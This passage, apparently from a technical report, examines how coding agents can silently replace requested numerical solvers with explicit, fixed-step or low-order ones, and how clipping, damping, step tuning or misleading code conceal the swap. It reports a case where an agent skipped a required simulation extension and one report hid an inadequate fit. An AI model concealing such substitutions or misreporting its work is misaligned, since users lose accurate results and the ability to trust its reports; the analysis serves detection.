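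At r = 0.51, just past the stability limit, the sawtooth's growth factor per step is −1.04. On a fine grid, the sawtooth starts as rounding error and takes about 820 steps to reach 1% of the solution and about 940 to equal it, so a 500-step test would still produce a clean plot.

Refining the grid makes the failure much more abrupt. Suppose the test grid has r = 0.4, where the sawtooth shrinks to 0.6 of its size each step and the solver works. For the production run, the user halves the spacing but keeps the same time step. Because r is inversely proportional to dx², it rises to 1.6, and the sawtooth is now multiplied by −5.4 each step. Rounding error grows as large as the solution in about 22 steps. Crank–Nicolson multiplies the sawtooth by (1 − 2r)/(1 + 2r), which is −0.52 at r = 1.6, so the sawtooth still shrinks after the same refinement.

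The user has to cut the time step to a quarter each time the grid spacing halves to keep the explicit code stable. Each halving therefore takes eight times as much computation in one dimension and sixteen times as much in two. The chemist's explicit loop needed more than 440,000 steps on a 32 by 32 grid and would need about 1.8 million on a 64 by 64 grid.

Wiggles alone don't prove that the code is explicit, however. At large r, Crank–Nicolson multiplies the sawtooth component by a factor close to −1 at each step, so a sharp starting profile can leave wiggles that fade very slowly. The trapezoidal rule, the time-stepping part of Crank–Nicolson, behaves the same way. In one of the University of Washington notebook's runs, the factor is −0.983, and about a quarter of the initial error remains after 80 steps. Implicit Euler removes such errors almost at once. A user who asks only for "an implicit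 method" could get either Crank–Nicolson or implicit Euler.

### Robertson's reactions and the cost of small steps

With an adaptive explicit solver, the symptom of the swap is a long run time, and the best-known illustration is a set of three chemical reactions that Robertson published in 1966. It is a standard test for stiff solvers, and more recently for language models that write them. INdAM-Bari Test Set group's *Problem ROBER* gives the equations for the concentrations of the three substances:

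y₁′ = −0.04y₁ + 10⁴y₂y₃

y₂′ = 0.04y₁ − 10⁴y₂y₃ − 3·10⁷y₂²

y₃′ = 3·10⁷y₂²

The run starts with y₁ = 1 and both y₂ and y₃ at zero. The second substance, y₂, never exceeds a few hundred-thousandths, but its fast reactions set the stability limit. The fastest decay rate is roughly 10⁴y₃ + 6·10⁷y₂.

Robertson's original problem ended at t = 40. The fast rate is then about 3,400, so explicit Euler can cover the interval in just under 70,000 steps, which takes very little time. Modern versions continue to t = 10¹¹. By then y₃ is almost 1 and the fast rate is 10,000, which limits the step to 0.0002. Explicit Euler would need about 5·10¹⁴ steps, which would take 16 years at a million steps per second. The implicit solvers in the INdAM-Bari results needed between 56 and 3,306 steps, depending on the solver and the tolerance.

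An explicit solver can finish a stiff problem and report success while doing far more work than an implicit one. *Solving a system of stiff ODEs*, from Learning Scientific Programming with Python, integrates an example to t = 500. SciPy's default explicit method evaluates the equations 6,123,410 times, while the implicit method Radau needs 248 evaluations. A user who sees only the final message, that the solver "successfully reached the end of the integration interval", can't tell that the explicit method did so much more work.

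The explicit result is also slightly off. Its last three values for y₂, all within 0.001 units of time, are 2.41, 2.48 and 2.73 millionths. Production and consumption of the second substance should nearly cancel by then, which puts y₂ at about 2.85 millionths. The step size is fluctuating around the solver's stability limit. The solver's default tolerance also permits errors of about a millionth, which is negligible for the other two concentrations but about a third of y₂.

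Implicit solvers can also give poor answers. In the INdAM-Bari results, VODE, a relative of the solver in the interstellar chemistry code UCLCHEM, reached t = 10¹¹ in 593 steps at the loosest tolerance, but at least one of the three concentrations had no correct digits. Another implicit solver, DASSL, failed at most of the tighter tolerances because its steps repeatedly failed the error test. Code that uses the requested implicit solver can therefore produce error messages that a cruder substitute would avoid.

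Changing a parameter can have the same effect as running for longer. SciML demonstrates this with the van der Pol oscillator, whose parameter μ sets the gap between its fast and slow timescales. An explicit adaptive solver completes the run at μ = 500, but at μ = 1,000,000 it reaches its step limit less than a third of the way through the interval. A successful test at the lower value would therefore be weak evidence that a production run at the higher one would finish.

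### Repairs that hide the swap

When an explicit run blows up, the obvious fix is to shorten the step. Qi (2026), in *Numerical PDEs*, reproduces error values from LeVeque's textbook for the Prothero–Robinson equation with a coefficient of 2,100 in place of 1,000. At t = 2, explicit Euler has an error of about 10⁷⁶ with a step of 0.001. With a step of 0.00095, only 5% shorter, the error is 0.0000003.

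An agent that keeps cutting the step until the run is stable will therefore reach an accurate answer quite suddenly. The answer is correct for that test, but the user asked for code without a stability limit and received code that has one, with a step just below it. A finer grid, a faster reaction or a different μ can lower the limit below that step and make the run unstable again, and the script may not explain why the step is 0.00095.

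Clipping, which replaces negative values with zero, is worse because it hides wrong answers while looking like a sensible precaution, since concentrations can't be negative. With explicit Euler and a step of 0.01, Robertson's y₂ is 0.0004 after one step and −0.047 after two. Without clipping, it reaches −668 on the third step and overflows on the ninth. With clipping, the program keeps running, but it creates matter every time it raises a negative value to zero. The three concentrations should always add up to 1, but after four steps they add up to 1.10. Rescaling them to sum to 1 after each step would hide this sign of the error.

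Implicit solvers can also produce negative values on this problem. The INdAM-Bari group notes that many codes fail on long runs because y₂ becomes negative and then heads towards minus infinity. This can happen because the rate of change of y₃ contains a square, so y₃ can never decrease. If a numerical error pushes y₃ above 1, the other two must add up to less than zero and stay there. *Benchmark*, in the documentation of PositiveIntegrators.jl, a Julia package for such problems, uses a better remedy than clipping. The solver rejects any step that produces a negative value and tries a shorter one.

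A third repair is to damp the update by mixing the new state with the old one. Suppose the code averages the two equally after each explicit step:

yₙ₊₁ = ½yₙ + ½(yₙ + hf(yₙ)) = yₙ + ½hf(yₙ)

This is explicit Euler with half the step, but the program's clock still advances by h, so the simulated process runs at half speed. In the heat equation, this has the same effect as halving the diffusion coefficient. The steady state is still correct, so a test that compares only the end of a long run could pass.

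On the Prothero–Robinson problem with h = 0.0025, this averaging changes the factor from −1.5 to −0.25, and the solution no longer blows up. The remaining error is about 0.001 sin t, which is too small to see on a plot but up to 800 times that of implicit Euler. Shortening the step doesn't reduce the error, because the damped code solves a different equation.

There is no published record of an agent using clipping or damping to stabilize an explicit solver presented as an implicit one. The closest case is the tuned multiplier in the galaxy project.

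### Implicit in name only

A program can set up the right implicit equation and then fail to solve it. This function looks like implicit Euler:

```
def implicit_euler_step(y, h):
    z = y                      # first guess for the new state
    for sweep in range(1):
        z = y + h * f(z)
    return z
```

The code uses fixed-point iteration, which puts a guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. It runs only one iteration, starting from the old state, so the result is y + h f(y), which is exactly an explicit Euler step. The name, the comment and the loop structure all make the method look implicit.

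More sweeps don't help on a stiff problem. For y′ = −Ly with x = Lh, one sweep gives the factor 1 − x, two give 1 − x + x² and three give 1 − x + x² − x³. These sums approach the correct backward Euler factor, 1/(1 + x), only if x is less than 1. At x = 2.5, they are −1.5, 4.75 and about −10.9. Fixed-point iteration therefore needs a step below 1/L to converge, which is half explicit Euler's stability limit. SciML's lecture notes call it "not appropriate for stiff differential equations" and recommend Newton's method instead.

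A single Newton step is quite different from a single fixed-point sweep. In the earlier example, f(y) = y² − y³ with y = 0.5 and h = 1, explicit Euler gave 0.625 and implicit Euler gave 0.648. One Newton step from the old state gives 0.5 + 0.125/0.75, or about 0.667, and a second gives 0.648. The first result isn't accurate, but the division by 0.75 uses the derivative of f, which provides the stability. On a linear problem, one Newton step solves the implicit equation exactly.

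Stopping after one Newton step is a recognised method called linearly implicit Euler, the simplest of the Rosenbrock methods, which solve linear systems instead of iterating to convergence. Rackauckas (2024), in *Differences Between Methods for Solving Stiff ODEs*, lists Rosenbrock methods among the standard choices for stiff problems. A user who asked for a fully converged solve should still be told about the substitution, but the code keeps the most important property, stability on stiff problems.

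Reusing an old Jacobian is an even milder change. SciML explains that solvers often keep the same Jacobian for several Newton iterations because computing and factorising it takes up most of the run time. If the iteration still converges, it converges to the same answer.

The other partial swap takes the stiff term from the previous step. This reverses a legitimate method. As Qi explains, implicit-explicit schemes treat the stiff part of an equation implicitly and the rest explicitly, which saves work without losing stability. In the chemist's Brusselator, diffusion is the stiff part. A program that handles the reactions implicitly but takes diffusion from the previous step could be described as semi-implicit, but it would still need its 440,000 steps.

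Lagging can also produce wrong results that remain bounded. Imagine two compartments that exchange a chemical at a fast rate K, so their concentrations, p and q, should quickly become equal. The code updates each one implicitly but uses the old value of the other:

pₙ₊₁ = (pₙ + Kh qₙ)/(1 + Kh), qₙ₊₁ = (qₙ + Kh pₙ)/(1 + Kh)

Each step multiplies the difference between the two compartments' concentrations by (1 − Kh)/(1 + Kh). At Kh = 100, this factor is −0.98, so the concentrations nearly swap at every step instead of evening out. The total amount of the chemical stays constant and neither concentration goes negative, so checks for conservation and negative values would not detect the problem.

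Whether a scheme is explicit depends on which quantities it takes from the previous step. In a heat equation where conductivity depends on temperature, a code may take the conductivity from the previous step and still solve for all the new temperatures together. The stiff part is then implicit, and the shortcut mainly reduces accuracy. If the code also takes the temperature differences from the previous step, the scheme is explicit.

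### Where explicit methods do as well or better

Some problems do call for an explicit method, even when a user has asked for an implicit one. Rackauckas (2025), in *Implicit ODE Solvers Are Not Universally More Robust than Explicit ODE Solvers*, disputes the common advice to switch to an implicit method whenever an explicit one runs into trouble. The main example is an oscillator that should circle forever:

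u₁′ = 500u₂, u₂′ = −500u₁

When Rackauckas solved an oscillating system with an explicit adaptive Runge–Kutta method at default settings, the solution kept circling and its energy drifted slightly upward. An implicit BDF solver gave a badly wrong solution, and some engineering packages that use implicit solvers by default showed the motion dying away to zero. Rackauckas warns that an implicit solver can similarly damp a fluid-flow model until fluid disappears from it.

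Implicit Euler's damping makes it safe on decaying problems, but it also shrinks oscillations that should keep a constant amplitude. Each step of size h divides the amplitude of an oscillation with angular frequency ω by √(1 + ω²h²). With 63 steps per cycle, the oscillation loses about 27% of its amplitude in one cycle.

This argument favours good explicit methods such as RK4 on oscillating problems, but it doesn't justify the chemist's explicit Euler loop. Explicit Euler multiplies the amplitude by the same square root at every step, so at 63 steps per cycle the oscillation grows by 37% each cycle. A shorter step slows the growth but can't stop it. At the same step size, RK4 loses less than a millionth of the amplitude per cycle.

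Explicit methods designed for extra stability can also compete on stiff problems. In *Are implicit schemes needed in adaptive time stepping for PDEs?*, Botchev (2026) asks how much an implicit scheme gains when accuracy already restricts the time step. One test was a heat equation whose conductivity depends on temperature. On a 512 by 512 grid, adaptive implicit Euler took 1,706 steps and a stabilised explicit scheme took 1,738. The explicit scheme had a smaller error, 0.0015 against 0.0023.

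Each of those explicit steps multiplies by the system's matrix many times, in a pattern based on Chebyshev polynomials that keeps fast errors under control. At the stiffest point of that run, Botchev's formula implies 69 multiplications per pass, while plain explicit Euler would need about 975 steps to cover the same time. The stabilised scheme is therefore much closer to an implicit method than to a simple loop.

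In Botchev's other problem, a flow carries heat around a square while the heat diffuses. There, the best alternative built only from matrix multiplications still lagged behind the implicit scheme, needing up to about 1,700 multiplications per step to match the implicit scheme's steps. Botchev considers such methods mainly because they are easier to run on massively parallel computers, where solving large linear systems is difficult. An agent that disclosed its departure from the requested scheme could legitimately give that reason.

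Linearised methods can also be a strong choice. In the PositiveIntegrators.jl comparison on Robertson's problem, the Rosenbrock method Rodas3 stood out among second- and third-order stiff solvers, including fully implicit ones. This was an exception to the benchmark's general recommendation of an implicit method such as KenCarp3 for high accuracy.

### When a correct implicit solver looks low-order

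A user who suspects a swap may halve the step and check how much the error falls. For a fourth-order method, it should fall by a factor of 16. On a stiff problem, it can fall by much less even when the implicit method is implemented correctly, an effect called order reduction.

The error comes from the intermediate states, called stages, that a Runge–Kutta method computes and combines into the new state. The stages are less accurate than the final result, but the method's coefficients make their errors cancel. The usual proof of this cancellation assumes that Lh is small. The terms that don't cancel contain powers of L, so they can dominate the error when Lh is large.

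*Adaptive Diagonally Implicit Runge–Kutta Methods Devoid of Order Reduction for Semilinear ODEs* (Roberts, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two established implicit methods, one of order four and one of order five, on a nonlinear version of the Prothero–Robinson problem. Both fell to order one when the stiffness was high relative to the step. Halving the step then only halves the error, as with either Euler method.

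On PDEs with boundary values that change over time, the same two methods showed orders of 2.5 and 2.25. These fractional orders come from thin layers next to the boundary, where the error is proportional to h². When a substance flows in across the boundary, the layer's thickness is proportional to h. Averaging the squared error over the region and taking the square root then gives √(h × h⁴) = h^2.5. With diffusion, the thickness is proportional to √h, which gives h^2.25. At order 2.25, halving the step h divides the error by about 4.8 instead of 16 or 32.

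Many of the solvers that a user might request lose order on stiff problems. *Stiff Norm Estimates for Variable-Stepsize Peer Two-Step Methods* (2026) tested several methods from the popular ESDIRK family on a Prothero–Robinson problem with a decay rate of 1,000, and all of them lost order when the step was longer than 0.001. Gauss–Legendre methods with s stages normally have order 2s, but *A new way of deriving implicit Runge-Kutta methods based on repeated integrals* (2024) gives their order as s on this kind of problem.

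How much order a method loses depends largely on the accuracy of its stages. *A Stiff Order Condition Theory for Runge-Kutta Methods Applied to Semilinear ODEs* (2025) explains that diagonally implicit methods, which solve for one stage at a time to save work, can't have a stage order above two. Instead of making the stages more accurate, Roberts and colleagues chose coefficients that cancel the error terms responsible for the loss. Their new fourth-order method kept its full order on the PDE tests but needed eight stages per step instead of five.

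A low measured order on a stiff problem is weak evidence of a swap, because a correct implicit method can also drop to order one. Raising the stiffness at a fixed step size and checking whether the run fails is more informative, and can reveal an explicit method when a convergence plot can't. At Lh = 100, explicit Euler multiplies errors by −99 at each step and soon fails, while a correct implicit method still returns a finite answer.

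## Fixed low-order steps in place of adaptive or high-order integrators

If a problem is not stiff, a cruder explicit method usually stays stable at the requested step size, so no instability reveals the substitution. The program finishes normally and returns an answer with fewer correct digits.

### An error too small to plot

Suppose a user asks for RK4 on y′ = −y, starting from y = 1 and running to t = 1 with h = 0.01. The exact final value is about 0.3679, and RK4's error is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the agent writes explicit Euler instead, the result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3660, and the error is about 0.0018.

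Euler's error is about sixty million times larger, but on a plot ten centimetres tall it amounts to less than 0.2 millimetres, so the two curves look identical. Euler's relative error is 0.5%, so both results also pass a test that allows a 1% error.

That relative error is roughly ht/2, so it reaches 1% at t = 2 and 5% at t = 10. This growth is hard to see on a plot because the solution is shrinking towards zero. To match the accuracy of RK4 with 100 steps at t = 1, explicit Euler would need about six billion steps, even ignoring rounding error. A user who needs only two digits can ignore the difference, but a user who asked for RK4 may well need more.

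On an oscillating problem, explicit Euler's error eventually becomes obvious because the growth in amplitude compounds at every step, as Rosen shows in *The Failure of Naive Integration*. For an oscillator with angular frequency ω = 1 and h = 0.01, the amplitude grows by only 0.005% per step, or about 3% over the 628 steps of the first period, which is easy to overlook on a plot. After 100 periods, the amplitude is 23 times too large. Halving the step still leaves it 4.8 times too large. RK4 at the original step loses less than a billionth of the amplitude over the same 100 periods.

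### What a symplectic integrator preserves

For systems that conserve energy, such as orbiting planets or vibrating molecules, a user may ask for a symplectic integrator. The simplest one, symplectic Euler, is very close to explicit Euler. Explicit Euler moves the object with its old velocity:

```
a = acceleration(x)
x = x + h * v
v = v + h * a
```

Symplectic Euler updates the velocity first and then moves the object with the new one:

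```
v = v + h * acceleration(x)
x = x + h * v
```

On a plot of the oscillator's velocity against its position, each state is a point. In the exact motion, a small patch of starting states moves around the plot and may change shape, but its area stays the same. When ω = 1, explicit Euler multiplies the area by 1 + h² at every step, while symplectic Euler keeps it exactly constant. All symplectic integrators preserve area in this way. With several moving objects, the conserved quantity is a sum of such areas, one for each position and its matching momentum.

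On the same oscillator, symplectic Euler exactly conserves x² − hxv + v². This quantity differs slightly from the true energy, so with h = 0.01 the energy fluctuates by about 0.5% in each direction but never drifts.

Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry*, show the same contrast for the Sun and the outer planets over 200,000 days. The planets spiral outwards with explicit Euler, while with implicit Euler they spiral inwards, fall into the Sun and are finally flung out. Symplectic Euler gives qualitatively correct orbits, even with a much longer step. All three methods are first-order, so order alone can't explain the difference.

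A symplectic method almost exactly solves a slightly altered system that has its own conserved energy. As a result, for a method of order r with step size h, the error in the original system's energy stays within a bound proportional to hʳ for a time that grows exponentially as h shrinks.

The positions are less reliable. In a two-body example from *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations* (2008), symplectic Euler slightly distorts the elliptical orbit and makes it rotate slowly. Its position error grows with time, though only linearly.

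An agent might replace a symplectic method with RK4 and regard the higher order as an improvement, but it may not be one in molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. The field's standard integrator is the Verlet method, a second-order symplectic scheme that calculates the forces once per step, while RK4 calculates them four times. A bond between carbon and hydrogen vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds (fs, 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and a typical step is 1 fs. If the bond behaves like a spring, RK4 at that step removes about 37% of the vibration's energy in every 1,000 steps, and a production run may take a million steps. *Interactive Physically-Based Simulation of Roadheader Robot* (2022) reports that RK4 was also accurate in short runs of a mechanical simulation but drifted in energy over long ones.

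Gauckler and colleagues warn that a symplectic method loses all its long-term benefits under standard step-size control. An agent that replaces fixed-step Verlet with an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver should therefore disclose that substitution too, even though the new solver is more sophisticated.

### Three femtoseconds instead of two

An agent can keep the requested integrator and still spoil the result by choosing the wrong time step. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) illustrate their error classes with this case in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*. If the user asks for 2 fs, a 1 fs step is a benign error that only wastes computing time. A 3 fs step is a silent error that corrupts the thermodynamics without a crash, and a 10 fs step is a loud error that crashes the simulation immediately.

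The 3 fs step is Park and colleagues' hypothetical illustration, not one they report an agent choosing, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for a carbon–hydrogen bond. Verlet is stable on such a bond for steps up to about 3.5 fs, so a 3 fs run would finish. But if a thermostat keeps the atoms' speeds at the right temperature, the bond's mean squared displacement is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ω²h²/4), where ω is the bond's angular frequency and h is the time step. It is 9% too large at 1 fs and almost four times too large at 3 fs. At 10 fs, the vibration grows about 31-fold per step.

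The silent errors that Park and colleagues observed mostly concerned analysis and procedure. Their multi-agent system, which runs on GPT-5 models, calculated how fast lithium ions diffuse through a battery electrolyte. Of 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, 4 had benign ones and 4 had silent ones. When a single agent did all the work, 12 of 30 runs had silent errors.

In four multi-agent runs, the agent reported a result without extending the simulation, although the written procedure required a longer simulation if a fit fell below a quality threshold. Three of the reports disclosed that the fit was inadequate, but one did not. The agent cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation, which may have encouraged the shortcut.

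Another departure from the procedure involved the time step. During the settling-in stage, the agent was supposed to give hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, which is three times as heavy. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so the simulation can take 2 fs steps. In four runs, the single agent skipped this substitution and doubled the computing time of that stage, presumably because it used shorter steps. This change is on the safe side and need not make the result worse.

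### Adaptive control, one step at a time

The adaptive procedure outlined earlier compares two answers of different accuracy at each step. Computing them separately would be expensive, so most solvers use an embedded pair, two formulas that share their evaluations of the rate of change. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the simplest example, which combines explicit Euler with the second-order Heun method:

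k₁ = f(t, y)

k₂ = f(t + h, y + hk₁)

Euler's result is y + hk₁, and Heun's is y + h(k₁ + k₂)/2. Their difference, h(k₂ − k₁)/2, estimates the error without further derivative evaluations.

For y′ = −y with y = 1, a tolerance of 0.001 and a first attempted step of h = 0.1, k₁ is −1 and k₂ is −0.9. Euler gives 0.9 and Heun gives 0.905, so their difference, the error estimate, is 0.005. That exceeds the tolerance, so the solver discards both results and does not advance the time.

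The estimate is proportional to h², so cutting it to a fifth takes a step √5 times shorter, about 0.045. Solvers usually choose a slightly shorter step to avoid another rejection. *Adaptive step size control* gives a typical safety factor of 0.9, which would shorten the step to 0.04, but also keeps each new step between half and twice the old one, so the second attempt uses 0.05. Its estimate, 0.00125, is still too large, so the solver rejects that step and tries 0.04. The estimate is now 0.0008, so the solver accepts the step and continues from Heun's value, 0.9608. As y decays, the estimate falls and the steps lengthen, reaching about 0.13 when y is 0.1.

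The difference between the two results measures the error of the lower-order one, but the solver continues from the higher-order one, according to lecture notes from WIAS Berlin, a mathematics institute. The estimate of 0.0008 is cautious here, since the accepted value is off by only about 0.00001.

A solver with many unknowns has to combine their error estimates into one number. *A Study of Fixed versus Adaptive Step Sizes for Phasor Dynamics Simulations* (Roberts, Birchfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the widely used solver IDA does this. IDA divides the estimated error of each unknown y by atol + rtol·|y|, where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. It then takes the root mean square of these ratios and accepts the step if the result is at most 1. Because this is an average, a step can be accepted even when one unknown has a large error, if the others have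 almost none. In the chemist's system of 2,048 unknowns, a single concentration could exceed its tolerance 45-fold in a step that the solver accepts.

### Events between two steps

Code with fixed steps never rejects a step, so it continues whatever happens within one. For example, suppose a tank initially contains none of a chemical, and the concentration y follows y′ = −y + g(t). The supply g is zero except between t = 5.01 and t = 5.04, when a pump adds the chemical at a rate of 100 and the true concentration jumps from zero to almost 3.

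With h = 0.1, explicit Euler evaluates the supply at 5.0 and 5.1, where it is zero. RK4 also evaluates it at 5.05, where it is zero too. In both programs, the tank stays empty for the whole run and no error is raised. Halving explicit Euler's step to 0.05 gives the same wrong answer because it still misses the pulse.

An adaptive solver can miss this pulse too. Nothing changes before t = 5.01, so every error estimate is zero and the steps grow to the maximum length the solver allows. If the user knows when an event will happen, the code should end a step at that time and restart, or limit the step length. Adaptive control is most useful when the event develops from the solution itself or changes the solution enough to affect the error estimate.

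Roberts and colleagues simulated ten seconds on seven synthetic electricity grids, each with a fault that lasted 0.15 seconds. With a fixed step of 1/240 of a second, a standard choice in the field, the error per step varied by more than ten orders of magnitude on the four grids where they examined it. The worst steps had errors of around 1%, and a disproportionate share of them occurred during the fault. An adaptive solver shortened its steps by several orders of magnitude when the fault began and again when it ended. On the six grids where they compared speed, it reached the accuracy of the fixed-step run 1.8 to 2.6 times faster.

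A fixed step can also become inadequate in a simulation of Mercury's orbit over billions of years. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (Zeebe, 2015) describes simulations of 1,600 versions of the Solar System with a fourth-order symplectic integrator. In ten of them, Mercury's orbit became very elongated. On such an orbit, Mercury moves fastest near the Sun and may pass close to Venus, so a fixed step that suits the rest of the orbit is too long for these brief episodes.

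Zeebe continued one such run twice from the same coordinates. With fixed steps of a quarter of a day, Mercury's orbit shrank abruptly after about 340,000 years and soon became unstable. With an adaptive solver, the orbit's size stayed fairly stable for several million years, and Mercury hit Venus after about 15 million years. The abrupt change was a numerical artefact, but the relative energy error at that moment was below 10⁻⁸, which could easily be mistaken for proof of accuracy. According to *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem* (2021), one reason is that an orbit's energy doesn't depend on how elongated it is, so an energy check can't directly reveal an error in Mercury's elongation.

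Fixed steps can still be adequate for estimating how often an outcome occurs, though predicting the fate of one particular orbit requires more accuracy. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) tested a fixed-step scheme on a thousand massless copies of Mercury and found that the results had converged at a step of 9.1 days. Zeebe's estimate of how often Mercury's orbit becomes very elongated, 0.6%, was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.8% in an earlier study that used a symplectic integrator throughout, although that study shortened its steps when the orbit became more elongated.

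Fixed explicit Euler steps are standard in some fields, so an agent that writes them may be copying the convention. *manylp* (Cumbo, 2026) describes them as standard in microbial growth simulations that solve an optimisation problem at every step. Switching to adaptive RK45 reduced the error in predicted biomass 83-fold, but the extra evaluations were practical only because Cumbo had first made the optimisation much faster.

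Adaptive steps can also be the wrong choice. Landers (2026), in *Solver Selection Guide*, runs a model of the ice ages that switches between two states when ice volume and sunlight cross certain thresholds. Over two million years, explicit Euler produced 20 deglaciations with steps of 2,000 or 4,000 years, but only 18 with steps of 10,000 years, because some crossings fell between steps. RK45 did worse because it calculates the rate of change at several trial times within each step. In this program, that calculation also updates the model's state, so a trial can leave the model in the wrong state. Landers therefore recommends fixed steps of at most 6,500 years. An agent asked for adaptive steps here could reasonably use fixed ones if it tells the user. It could also rewrite the model so that only accepted steps change the state.

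### Code that looks adaptive, and code that looks fixed

Someone reading code to identify its method can mistake an adaptive solver for a fixed-step one, or the reverse. Evenly spaced output often causes the first mistake, because an adaptive solver can choose its own steps and then interpolate the solution at whatever times the user wants to store. In OpenPNM, a Python package for simulating transport in porous materials, the user can set `saveat` to a single number, the interval between stored results. The underlying solver is SciPy's adaptive RK45, and `saveat` affects only its output. A results table with a row every 0.1 seconds is therefore no evidence of fixed steps, and reducing `saveat` makes the plot smoother without making the solution more accurate.

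The opposite mistake is to trust an argument that the code never uses:

```
def integrate(f, y, t_end, rtol=1e-8):
    h = 0.01
    for n in range(round(t_end / h)):
        y = y + h * f(n * h, y)
    return y
```

This function accepts a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸ but takes fixed explicit Euler steps, so tightening the tolerance has no effect. Landers describes a similar problem in ClimateCritters, a Python package of simple climate models. A user can attach random noise to a model and then select RK45, which never calls the noise function. The program then returns a smooth, plausible curve without the requested randomness.

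Code that does call an adaptive solver can also be much less accurate than the user expects. SciPy's `solve_ivp` defaults to a relative tolerance of 10⁻³ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Landers gives these values, and Effluent's *Solver parameters* lists the same ones for a package that passes its settings directly to `solve_ivp`. Roberts and colleagues had to set relative tolerances between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to match the accuracy of fixed quarter-cycle steps on their grids. They used a different solver, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but SciPy's default relative tolerance is looser than all of them.

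The effect of a relative tolerance also depends on the units. At 288 kelvin, SciPy's default permits an estimated error of about 0.29 degrees per step. If the code expresses the same temperature in Celsius, as about 15 degrees, the default permits only about 0.015 degrees.

Landers compared the default relative tolerance with 10⁻⁸ on a simple climate model. With the default, the temperature appeared to drift by a few thousandths of a degree after it should have settled. When the model included ice that reflects sunlight, which gives it both a warm and a cold stable state, some runs briefly and spuriously moved towards the wrong state. All of them reached the correct final temperature, so a test of the end state would have passed.

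ClimateCritters normally sets a tighter tolerance than SciPy's default, but passing an empty set of solver options, `kwargs={}`, restores SciPy's defaults. This makes the answer less accurate, which few readers would expect from an empty argument.

### High order in name only

A program can contain the correct formula for a high-order method and still converge slowly, because the error of the whole calculation is only as small as its least accurate part. One way to lose order is to evaluate a time-dependent term at the wrong moment. This version of RK4 has the right weights but uses the starting time in every stage:

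```
k1 = f(t, y)
k2 = f(t, y + h/2 * k1)    # should use t + h/2
k3 = f(t, y + h/2 * k2)    # should use t + h/2
k4 = f(t, y + h * k3)      # should use t + h
y = y + h/6 * (k1 + 2*k2 + 2*k3 + k4)
```

For y′ = cos t, all four stages give the same value, so the step is identical to explicit Euler but uses four times as many derivative evaluations. With h = 0.01, the error at t = 1 is about 0.0023, compared with about 3 × 10⁻¹² for correct RK4. But on y′ = −y, where the rate doesn't depend explicitly on time, the faulty code is still fourth-order. An agent that verifies its integrator on exponential decay, the most common test problem, won't find this bug.

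Interpolating stored data can have the same effect even if every stage uses the right time. *KELP v1.0* (Kuznetsov, Androsov and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tracks particles in ocean currents and is designed for coding agents to operate. The program interpolates between velocities that an ocean model has saved at intervals. In an eight-hour test with hourly velocities and linear interpolation, RK4 and a second-order Runge–Kutta method both missed the true position by 55.8 metres, whatever the time step, because the error came entirely from the interpolation. Cubic interpolation reduced the error to about 3.7 metres, which RK4 reached with a one-hour step.

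Kuznetsov and colleagues added this finding to the instructions that agents read before preparing a run. The default is now the second-order method with linear interpolation, and the instructions pair RK4 with cubic interpolation. Without this guidance, an agent could use RK4 as requested but with linear interpolation, and the user would get none of RK4's extra accuracy.

Multistep methods reuse values from earlier steps, so they need another method to start a run, and a low-order starting method can reduce the order of the whole solution. The fourth-order Adams–Bashforth method needs three extra starting values, and the easiest way to get them is to take three explicit Euler steps. On y′ = −y with h = 0.01, the method's own error at t = 1 is about 10⁻⁹, but the Euler steps add an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ that later steps can't remove. Halving the step then divides the total error by about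 4 instead of 16. Starting with RK4 avoids the problem. The second-order Adams–Bashforth method needs only one extra value, and a single Euler step is accurate enough to preserve its order.

Operator splitting, which solves parts of an equation one after another, introduces an error of its own. For example, y′ = 1 − y, which settles at y = 1, can be split into decay, y′ = −y, and supply, y′ = 1. If the code solves each part exactly with a step size of h = 0.1, decay first, the solution settles at about 1.051. With supply first, it settles at about 0.951. Using RK4 for the two parts wouldn't remove this 5% error, because the code already solves them exactly.

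The usual remedy is Strang splitting, a second-order method that takes a half-step of decay, a full step of supply and another half-step of decay. Here it settles at 0.9996. The code for the two versions looks much the same, and a user who asked for "RK4 with operator splitting" could receive either.

Established scientific software also uses first-order splitting. *Leveraging higher-order time integration methods for improved computational efficiency* (Dong, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examines the rain calculations in a major US climate model. The model uses explicit Euler for most processes and first-order splitting to combine them, with a fixed step of 300 seconds. Limiters keep quantities such as rain mass from becoming negative, much like the clipping that can hide an unstable explicit solver.

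In a simplified version of the model, the rain mass differed from an accurate reference solution by 78%. The difference barely shrank until the step was more than 100 times shorter, and shortening the step enough to resolve the rain took about 40 times the original run time. An adaptive second-order Runge–Kutta method came close to the reference in 2.6 times the original run time.

Dong and colleagues note that modellers may compensate for such errors by retuning the physical parameters, and may then have to retune them whenever the time step changes. An agent that imitates established code could therefore reproduce the crude scheme without the tuning that made it acceptable.

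In an implicit method, the equation solver can also limit how small the error gets. When Roberts and colleagues used very short fixed steps on their largest grid, solving the equation at each step more precisely improved the answer. Beyond a certain point, shortening the step alone helps little, and a convergence plot flattens even though the time-stepping formula is correct.

Boundary values that change with time can reduce a high-order integrator to first order if the code handles them incorrectly. For example, a program might simulate a heated rod whose end warms by one degree per minute, using RK4 steps of 10 seconds. If the code sets the end temperature at the start of each step and keeps it for all four stages, the boundary lags by 5 seconds on average, or about 0.08 degrees. Halving the step only halves this error. A correct program can also lose some order at such a boundary, through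 order reduction, but it doesn't lag this much. A test that holds the end at a constant temperature won't reveal the mistake, because the old and new boundary values are the same.

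## Coarse finite differences in place of finite-element and spectral methods

An agent can also simplify how a program represents space, using finite differences on a rectangular grid when the user asked for finite elements or a spectral method. None of the recorded cases involves this swap, so the evidence again comes from numerical analysis.

### What a rectangular grid leaves out

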